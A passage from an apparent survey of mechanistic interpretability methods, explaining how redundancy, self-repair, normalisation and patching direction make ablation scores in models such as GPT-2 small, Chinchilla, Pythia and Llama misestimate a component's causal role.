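Philosophers of causation knew about this problem long before interpretability research began. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers inherited it along with the counterfactual theory of causation. In David Lewis's 1973 version, an event E depends causally on an event C if E would happen if C happened, and would not happen if C did not. An ablation tests the second condition by removing a component and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

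In the standard counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so by the removal test neither throw caused the breakage. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there. Suzy's throw clearly caused the breakage, but it also fails the removal test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

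Mueller classes backup heads as preemption, since the backup has no marginal effect while the primary component is active. According to Mueller, a simple ablation would find the primary, but would find the backup only after the primary was removed. The toy model suggests that ablation can miss the primary too, because with a perfect backup, ablating the primary, A, changes nothing. GPT-2 small comes close to this. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, ablating the name movers one at a time lowered the logit difference by a total of only 0.30, against a direct contribution of 2.52. Wang and colleagues could find the name movers because path patching to the logits freezes all the other heads, which stops the backups from responding.

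For overdetermination, Heimersheim and Nanda recommended a different remedy, patching in both directions, and Mueller agrees. Suppose two components both copy x, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Noising either component alone has no effect, but denoising either one fully restores the output. Denoising does not detect the dormant backup C, however, because C's clean activation is 0 and there is nothing to restore.

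Mueller also proposes injecting high activations into inactive components. Setting C to 1 would raise the output, but C never takes that value in the intact model. The test would also pick out any component that can push the output towards the answer, even one that never does so for this task.

Mueller considers preemption easier to search for than overdetermination, because one can remove the components already found and test the rest again. A search for overdetermination has no obvious starting point. In 2024 Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each contribution can be measured.

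Mueller argues that the redundant parts these methods miss may not be random, so the large number of parts to search through may not excuse missing a few. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the published circuits will systematically leave those kinds out. Mueller also points out that researchers apply a threshold and discard small effects. This can remove partial causes, which should otherwise show up as small numbers because effects in a neural network come in degrees, unlike the breaking of the bottle. Head 10.6's intact contribution, 0.07 out of 2.57, would fall below many such thresholds.

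Wang and colleagues' own response was to add a test called completeness. For every set K of heads in the circuit, one removes K from both the circuit and the full model and compares what is left:

incompleteness for K = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. The removal matters because a comparison without it would have missed the backups. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 0.46 gap of the 26-head circuit. When Wang and colleagues removed whole groups of heads, the full model kept much more of the behaviour than the smaller circuit did. The 26-head circuit held up under those removals, but it failed a search for the worst possible K, which produced a score of 3.09 against an original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit is therefore still incomplete,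 even though it includes the eight backups.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned the search for backups into a general procedure. The analyst supplies a primary set S, here the three name movers, and the procedure ranks every other head by how much its importance grows when S is removed:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. For each candidate head u, ablate u alone and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
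3. Ablate all of S together and save the new logits.
4. For each candidate, ablate S and u together and record the further change relative to step 3, δ(u | S).
5. Compute the score E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u)).

E measures the size of a change v in the logits. It is the variance of v across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities p and averaged over prompts:

E(v) = mean over prompts of Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², with v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ

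Subtracting v̄ removes any shift that raises all logits equally, and the weights make likely tokens count for more. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so the method needs no labels.

In the toy model, where the output is a single number, we can use the squared change instead. C then scores 1 − 0 = 1, and a component that never affects the output scores 0. The procedure subtracts E(δ(u)) so that a head that is equally important with and without S also scores 0.

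The growth comes from interactions. Removing A or C alone from the toy model has no effect, but removing both causes a drop of 1, which is the interaction between them. With three name movers, a candidate can interact with each of them, with each pair and with all three. Gong and colleagues prove that δ(u | S) − δ(u) equals the sum of all these interactions. Measuring this difference for 141 candidates takes 283 ablated runs over the prompts. Calculating only the interactions with single name movers would take 567.

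They also prove that a large class of scores cannot do this job. Their proof constructs a model with a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both of which have activation 1 in the intact model. The logits are

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q) b] w

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, w is some direction in the logits, and n appears nowhere. While q is 1 the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating b changes nothing, and neither does ablating n. The derivative of the logits with respect to b is (1 − q)w, which is zero, and the derivative with respect to n is zero too. The two components have the same activation, the same derivative and the same ablation effect, so any score computed from those three quantities must rank them equally. Once q drops to 0 the bracket equals b. Ablating b now removes w from the logits, while ablating n still does nothing.

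The proof applies to scores that use only this record of a single component, so it doesn't rule out every measurement of the intact model. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of each head's output rises and falls with the size of the name movers' output, and this identified the backups almost as well as their method. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the last word to the right name did slightly better than their method. Neither ranking involves removing anything, but both require knowing which heads are the name movers or what name movers do.

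### How well the method recovers the backups

The main test was whether the method ranks the eight backups above the other 133 candidates. Gong and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, so 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. AtP*, a gradient-based estimate of each head's effect, reached 0.665, the best of four scores from the intact model. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, gave 0.758.

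Because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups, the method can score an AUC of 0.941 and still rank many other heads above some of the backups. Its top eight heads included four backups, and its top twenty included about six. AtP* had none in its top eight.

The ranking doesn't identify the backups when arbitrary heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall disturbance of the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This is good evidence that the ranking depends on which heads are missing.

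The benchmark is somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backups by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues used only the intact model to draw up a second list of five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little. Three of the five are also on the original list. On the second list, the method scored 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

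They then added the method's top eight heads to a version of the circuit without backups. Their incompleteness measure compares how much the circuit and the full model each lose when the name movers are removed, which amounts to Wang and colleagues' test for a single choice of K. Adding the eight heads lowered the measure from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. But a low value doesn't prove that the circuit contains the right heads. Heads chosen only by their effect after the name movers were removed lowered it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup.

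The advantage over simpler scores is much less clear outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues measured repair directly by fixing one head at a time to its output from the intact model, so that it could not respond to the removal. Their score correlated positively with the measured repair in eleven of twelve such tests, which covered four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the main induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by each method. Removing the heads chosen by their score did more damage than removing random heads in every model, but removing those chosen by AtP* did slightly more damage on average.

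The procedure also needs a primary set of heads to start from. Given only one of the three name movers, it reached an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three reduced the AUC to 0.74. For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers. For a behaviour whose main heads are unknown, the analyst would have to guess which heads to remove, and there are far too many possible sets to try them all.

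### Which backups change

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how each of the eight heads responds to the loss of the name movers. Using 1,000 pairs of prompts, they measured each head's noising effect on the logit difference in the intact model, and how far that effect changed once they had ablated all three name movers. Adding the change to the intact effect gives the last column below:

| Head | Behaviour | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
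|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | promotes the repeated name | −0.359 | 0.237 |
| 10.2 | copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 10.6 | like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 11.9 | copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | attends to the second mention of the repeated name | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 10.1 | like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.10 | like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |

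Of the four heads that behave most like name movers, only 10.6 has a clearly larger effect after the ablation. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have about the same effect as before. The largest changes are in heads that behave less like name movers. Head 10.2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 goes from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond to the removal of the name movers, which are in layers 9 and 10. All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so the removal cannot change what a head in layer 9 reads, and 9.0 and 9.7 write exactly the same vectors as before. They could still pass Wang and colleagues' 2 per cent cutoff, because it applied to the size of a head's effect after the removal, not to how much that effect had grown.

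This result can be consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' direct contribution triples, because the two studies measured different things. Gong and colleagues summed the direct contributions of eight heads, and that sum can triple even if some heads' contributions don't change. The sum leaves out the reactions of later heads, which a noising effect includes. Gong and colleagues also replaced activations with zeros, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from the corrupted prompt.

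The conditional co-ablation score differs even more, because it covers the whole output distribution. Gong and colleagues report that, by their measure, less than 1 per cent of each backup head's effect lay along the difference between the two names. A head that began to promote names in general would score well on their method but barely change the logit difference.

Researchers usually take a backup head to be one that matters little until another head fails. Head 10.2 fits that description, and 10.6 and 11.9 fit it loosely. Heads 9.0, 9.7, 10.1 and 10.10 have much the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so "parallel" would describe them better. Head 11.2 doesn't fit either, because it pushes the model towards the wrong name until the name movers are removed. All eight heads had a direct effect above 2 per cent in a model without name movers. Gong and colleagues' 0.941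 measures agreement with that list of eight, so a method that correctly found no growth in head 9.0's effect on the logit difference would score lower for it.

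## Compensation after ablation in larger models

When the name movers in GPT-2 small were ablated, later heads compensated, which made the name movers look unimportant. The same thing happens in larger models and on ordinary text. Researchers disagree about why, and the explanation affects what we can infer about the intact model from an ablation score.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. One prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". They ablated each attention and MLP layer at the last position by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then compared the effect on the logit of the most likely next token with the layer's logit attribution for that token.

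For most prompts and layers, the ablation score was smaller than the attribution. This was unexpected because removing a layer removes its direct contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it, so the ablation score should be at least as large. The two scores also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

To find the cause, they recalculated every layer's attribution after each ablation. In their main example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20 but hardly changed those of the other attention layers. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Many of the late MLP layers lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the attention layer promoting that token was ablated.

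McGrath and colleagues then summed the changes in the direct contributions of all later layers and compared the total with the direct effect of the layer they had removed. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Removing a layer that adds 2 to the logit would therefore lower it by only about 0.6. The removed layer's direct effect predicted the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance. Early layers showed the opposite mismatch, with large total effects and almost no direct effect, and the last layers had too few layers after them for much compensation.

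The source of the compensation also changed with depth. After early ablations, most of it came from attention layers. After ablation at layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLP layers that lowered the token's logit less than before.

A toy model from the same paper shows why this matters. The output is y = x + f, where x equals the input u and f is a later component that responds to x. Two different versions of f leave the output unchanged when we set x to zero:

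| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| f in the intact model | −u | 0 |
| f after x is set to 0 | 0 | u |
| Change in f | +u | +u |
| Output, before and after | 0 | u |

In both versions, the ablation has no net effect and f's contribution rises by u. The versions differ in what f adds in the intact model, which can't be seen from the changes alone.

The Chinchilla result also showed that compensation does not require dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as a cause, because the model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can work without it.

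### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time and measured the effect on ordinary text from the models' training data. For Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, they used a million tokens. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

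self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when we remove the head. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Most heads have a noticeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda concentrated on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair on these tokens. The compensation was incomplete on average and very uneven. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, they found no clear relationship between its direct effect on a token and the result of removing it. They concluded that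 self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

They identified two causes of self-repair. One is the final normalisation. Pythia's attention heads and MLP blocks run in parallel within each layer, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head, and even these heads showed self-repair.

### Compensation by normalisation

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the stream is the sum of two writes at right angles, p with length 3 and q with length 4. The sum has length 5, so after division by the length, q's contribution is 4/5 = 0.8. If we remove p, the length falls to 4 and q's contribution rises to 4/4 = 1.0. This is an increase of a quarter, even though no other component has changed what it writes.

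If both writes promote the right answer, its logit is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 in the intact model and 1.0 without p. Logit attribution gives p a score of 0.6, but removing p costs only 0.4, and the missing 0.2 looks like the work of a backup. Rushing and Nanda derive the general rule for a head with only the normalisation after it:

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDE

Here σ and σ′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and logit is the original logit. In the example this gives 0.25 × 1.4 − 1.25 × 0.6 = −0.4, as expected.

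The effect compensates for the loss only if removing the head reduces the norm of the residual stream. This is likely when the head strongly promotes the right token, since other components probably write in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The factor σ fell on 91 per cent of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99 per cent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. Even a small fall can matter, because σ/σ′ multiplies the whole logit. If σ/σ′ is 1.02, a token whose logit is 10 higher than another's extends its lead by 0.2.

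It is hard to say how much of self-repair normalisation explains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it restores about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Some tokens' shares were enormous, so they had to cap each share between 0 and 100 per cent to get a stable average. They acknowledge that the figure could instead mean that normalisation more than makes up for the head's whole effect in 30 per cent of cases. The estimate is good evidence that normalisation contributes to self-repair, but it does not measure how much.

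### Components that stop opposing the answer

The other cause was individual MLP neurons that, in the intact model, lower the logit of the token the head promotes. Removing the head also removes this suppression, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. The heads that erase L0H2's output in GELU-4L would respond in the same way if L0H2 were removed.

A few neurons can account for much of the repair. After one late head in Llama-7B was removed, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. In the smaller models examined, such neurons usually had a negative effect before the ablation. But the neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of the tokens. Many other neurons changed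 slightly, in both directions, so a few neurons explain only part of the repair.

The best-understood case of this kind is attention head 10.7 (also written L10H7) in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) showed that the head plays the same role on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

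This behaviour is visible in the head's weights. For 85 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens the head suppresses most. Replacing the head with a stripped-down version that could only suppress tokens the model was already predicting preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, averaged over web text.

Copy suppression produces self-repair automatically. When ablation stops the name movers from predicting "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress, so it lowers Mary's logit less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference rose after this kind of ablation. The two negative heads together accounted for 39 per cent of the total rise.

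When the name movers predict a name, the negative heads attend more to it and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend less to it. The backup heads raise the logit of a name they attend to, so they copy the name more when the name movers are removed. They also seem to respond to a different signal than the negative heads do. McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that promotes the right name from the input that most of the backup heads received from the name movers, and those heads' contributions hardly changed.

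### Varying the signal gradually

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, later components always respond to the ablated component's signal in fixed proportion, so an ablation reduces that signal without switching anything on. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, and a sudden switch could produce the same two measurements as a proportional response.

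They therefore changed the signal gradually. The models judged statements true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. They measured the output as the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's. In each of four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that carried slightly more than half of the effect.

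Write a for a core neuron's activation on the prompt and a′ for its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. The dose λ sets the activation to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

At a dose of +1, the neuron has its normal activation. At 0, its activation is halfway between its values on the two prompts and carries no information about the verdict. At −1, it has the partner's activation and signals the opposite verdict.

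An ordinary ablation also gives a dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Replacing it with the average, 4, is a dose of 0, but replacing it with zero is a dose of −2, which pushes towards the wrong verdict more strongly than the false statement does. If the activations are 4.5 and 3.5, replacing with zero is a dose of −8. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that replacing the activation of name mover 9.6 with its average gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40 per cent of prompt pairs, compared with 8 per cent for name mover 9.9.

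At each dose they measured what a later unit r contributes. They replaced its activation with the one it takes on the partner prompt, with the core's signal scaled in the same way, and recorded how far the correct verdict's lead fell. A positive contribution E means that r supports the verdict. Their law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant *own* is the part of r's contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and the slope γ is how much r's contribution changes per unit of that signal. r is a counterweight if γ is negative, because its response then opposes the core's signal, and a relay if γ is positive.

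One neuron in Qwen has an own value of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. The law predicts that it contributes −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 without the core's signal and −0.63 with the signal reversed. The measured contributions were about −2.87 in the intact model and −0.50 with the signal reversed. Removing the signal weakens the neuron's opposition to the correct verdict by 1.16 logits. A researcher who looked only at this change would record it as self-repair, even though the neuron still opposes the correct verdict.

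### How well the dose law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, mostly single neurons and some directions inside attention heads. Sixty-eight had slopes that differed reliably from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. In these four models, a unit counts as following the law if its slope differs reliably from zero, so the count of 68 doesn't by itself show that the responses are straight lines.

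Straight lines fitted to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted much of the variation at +½ and −½, which were left out of the fit. They explained between 65 per cent (Mistral) and 91 per cent (Llama) of the variance at these new doses. A unit that did not respond until the signal fell below some threshold would have produced a step, and most units evidently did not produce one. Curves through the same three points predicted the new responses better than the lines did, so the true responses bend slightly. Beyond −1, where the activations are more extreme than either prompt produces, most responses flatten and the law no longer holds.

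They also checked whether normalisation could explain the changes. For one strongly responding neuron in each of three models, it accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the change in contribution. Some of these neurons went from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and multiplying by a positive number cannot reverse a contribution's sign. Rushing and Nanda's estimate is much larger, but the results are compatible because deleting a component usually reduces the residual stream's norm, while swapping in the partner's activation need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that their bound does not apply to deletion.

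A unit's slope also tends to be larger when its input weights align better with the vector the core writes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the sensitivity is a property of the trained network, not an artefact of the intervention. The alignment score has no sign, so it doesn't show the direction of the unit's effect. It also correlates about as strongly with the unit's effect in the intact model as with the slope.

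The main weakness is that the sample included only neurons and directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake", so it would have missed a backup that worked in some other way. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes this sample and is weak evidence about the models as a whole. The four large models were also tested on only one task.

The IOI circuit provided a test on components that other researchers had chosen. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in the two layers above them:

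| Head | Role according to Ahmad and colleagues | Slope γ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | backup | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | no |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | no |
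| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | no |

(Head 11.6 is not one of Wang and colleagues' eight backups.) Here the criterion also required that the response not be strongly curved. All seven heads that passed are counterweights, and the copy suppression head has by far the steepest slope. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. Head 11.10's response was curved but became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 together with the name movers. This fits McDougall and colleagues' earlier finding that 11.10 suppresses more when 10.7 suppresses less.

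The set of seven is somewhat fragile. Without the measurement at the normal dose, two of the ten heads no longer had reliable slopes, and one head that the name movers cannot influence appeared to have a reliable slope.

### Recruitment or standing opposition

Under the recruitment account, a component contributes little while the primary component works and takes over when the primary fails. Under the standing-opposition account, the component counteracts the primary in the intact model and does so less when the primary is removed. Ahmad and colleagues favour standing opposition, but their law is also compatible with other accounts.

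At the normal dose of +1, the law gives a contribution of own + γ, which can be positive even if γ is negative. One direction in a Mistral attention head has an own value of 0.302 and a γ of −0.083, so it counts as a counterweight but still supports the verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model. The dormant backup in the earlier toy model, C = x(1 − A), also fits the law. On the clean prompt it contributes 1 − A, so with A as the dose, own is 1, γ is −1, and the contribution in the intact model is exactly zero. A straight line therefore rules out a switch, but not a component that the primary holds at zero and that takes over as the primary weakens.

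To separate the possibilities, one would measure a component's contribution in the intact model and then at several doses within the natural range:

| Contribution in the intact model | As the primary's signal falls | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| about zero | stays flat, then jumps | a backup that switches on |
| about zero | rises steadily | a backup that the primary inhibits in proportion |
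| negative | rises steadily towards zero | standing opposition |

Measurements support standing opposition for some components. The late MLP layers in Chinchilla, many of the neurons Rushing and Nanda studied, and head 10.7 all lower the answer's logit before any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that such opposition is common in models running normally. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling the earlier layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and the opposition changed almost linearly with the scaling.

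This evidence is limited because Patrawala and colleagues compared whole output vectors, which may have little to do with the logit of any particular answer. They also found no such pattern in GPT-2, where researchers first discovered backup heads. In some layers of the other models, removing the earlier layer's output made the next layer write in the direction of the removed output, rather than merely stop opposing it. They caution that this could come from a separate self-repair mechanism, or from putting the model in a state it never normally reaches.

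The backup heads fit the middle row of the table better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 10.2 starts slightly positive, though head 11.2 starts negative, and Gong and colleagues saw the backups respond gradually. Rushing and Nanda explain such heads with what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, several heads can do the same job, the earliest does it and signals that it is done, and the later ones then contribute less. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names, which supports the hypothesis. They also note that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have replacements, which is evidence against it as a general account.

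Ahmad and colleagues are therefore probably right that most of this compensation is graded rather than all-or-nothing. Their stronger claim, that the compensating components already oppose the primary component in the intact model, holds for only some components. Nobody has yet measured both the starting point and the slope for every later component in a large model without first selecting components by what they write.

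### What an ablation score measures

Suppose a component directly adds 2 to the logit difference, and ablating it lowers the output by 0.6. The two accounts give different pictures of the intact model:

| | Recruitment | Standing opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 |
| After the ablation | 0 + 1.4 = 1.4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Ablation score | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under recruitment, the intact model's answer depends entirely on what this component writes. The score of 0.6 measures how much the model loses after later components compensate, so it understates the component's role in the answer. Under standing opposition, later components already cancel 1.4 of the 2 in the intact model. The ablation score then accurately measures the component's net contribution, and logit attribution misleads, as it does for L0H2. To tell which case applies, a researcher has to look at what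 the later components contribute in the intact model as well as how their contributions change after ablation.

Compensation by normalisation fits neither explanation, because no component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation factor during the ablation, which removes this part of the discrepancy but leaves the other responses in place. They are not very worried about the consequences for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and even a large reduction in their scores seldom hides them. Lower scores can still wrongly exclude components near the threshold.

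If the dose law holds, comparing ablation scores is riskier. A unit with slope γ compensates by −γ times the reduction in dose. For the Qwen neuron, this is 1.16 logits when the ablation removes the core's signal and 2.32 when it reverses the signal. Two studies of the same component can therefore report different amounts of self-repair just because their replacement activations corresponded to different doses.

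## Patching in two directions gives two rankings

Two studies of the same component can also get different results because they patched in opposite directions. Noising puts the corrupted run's activation into the clean run, while denoising puts the clean run's activation into the corrupted run, so the rest of the model is in a different state each time. The two scores can therefore differ greatly, and more data won't remove the difference.

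### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explained the disagreement with logic gates. Suppose components A and B both have activation 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. If the output is A AND B, it is 1 only when both components are 1. Noising A in the clean run leaves A at 0 and B at 1, so the output falls from 1 to 0. Denoising A in the corrupted run leaves A at 1 and B at 0, so the output stays at 0. With A OR B, the results are the other way round:

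| Output | Clean run | Clean run, A corrupted | Corrupted run, A clean | Corrupted run | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the gate in the last row an ADDER. Its inputs contribute independently, so patching in either direction gives the same score.

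Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND gate with an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer promotes "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising detects the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising detects only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel", but the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron's activation works because it already reflects both words. Denoising can therefore favour late components, whose clean activations contain the results of earlier steps.

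Chen and colleagues apply the gates to the connections (edges) between components. They prove that noising recovers all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but not all those of OR gates, while denoising recovers all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but not all those of AND gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of how further training changes circuits, uses the same scheme.

The number of inputs to an OR gate that noising misses depends on the search procedure. A greedy search, such as the widely used ACDC algorithm, tests edges one after another and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. If an OR gate has inputs A and B and the search noises A first, the output doesn't change, so it removes A. When it noises B, the output drops to 0, so it keeps B. The search finds only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the search order.

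Methods that estimate effects from gradients detect neither input. In Chen and colleagues' toy model, the OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x = A + B and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the clean run x is 2, and a small change in x leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero for both inputs. Their AND gate, ReLU(x − 1), causes the same problem for denoising, because x is 0 in the corrupted run and a small change in x leaves the output at 0.

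They also searched GPT-2 small in both directions and labeled edges AND if only noising found them, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. On the IOI task, AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For instance, induction heads took input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, as expected of redundant heads.

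To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges from each gate. As expected from the labels, removing a second edge did little further damage at AND gates, and removing one edge did little damage at OR gates. The labels still depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising search keeps more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabeled AND. Chen and colleagues keep the same number of edges from each search, which reduced these errors in a test on the IOI task.

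Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but this only partly fits the earlier toy model of a dormant backup. The primary component scores like an input to an OR gate, but the backup scores 0 when patched in either direction.

### The interaction term

Gates are all-or-nothing, while most effects in a language model are a matter of degree. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the disagreement with a formula that covers both cases. For a component C, it uses four runs of the model: the clean run, the corrupted run, and each of these with C's activation swapped. Y is again the output measure, and the interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect:

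interaction = Y(clean) − Y(clean; C ← corrupted) − Y(corrupted; C ← clean) + Y(corrupted)

The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. For component A in the AND gate, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In the OR gate it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and in the ADDER it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

This equation holds for any network because it is plain arithmetic. The interaction measures how much C's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. If it is positive, C matters more when the other components have their clean activations, and if it is negative, C matters less.

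Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE). The names come from mediation analysis in epidemiology, where *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula for an exposure and a mediator. (Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call pure, so the terms can confuse readers who know his work.)

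Neither denoising nor noising measures C's effect independently of context. Calling the denoising effect "pure" can therefore mislead, because it implies that denoising isolates what C does by itself and that noising adds an interaction to this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that denoising measures the effect of paths through C while everything that bypasses C stays at its corrupted value, but those corrupted values are also a context. If we swapped the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the two effects would trade places, apart from their signs, and the interaction would stay the same.

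### When the interaction disappears

Let m be the change in C's output between the two prompts, and let b be the change in everything else in the residual stream at the point where C writes. Let z be the stream there in the corrupted run, and let Ψ be the function that later layers apply to turn the stream into the output measure. The outputs of the four runs are then Ψ(z + m + b), Ψ(z + b), Ψ(z + m) and Ψ(z). Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

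interaction = mᵀ H b

|interaction| ≤ ‖m‖ · ‖b‖ · K

H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four streams. K is the largest curvature of Ψ in that parallelogram. The interaction is zero if C's output or the rest of the stream is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of m and b on the output add, as they do when everything downstream is linear.

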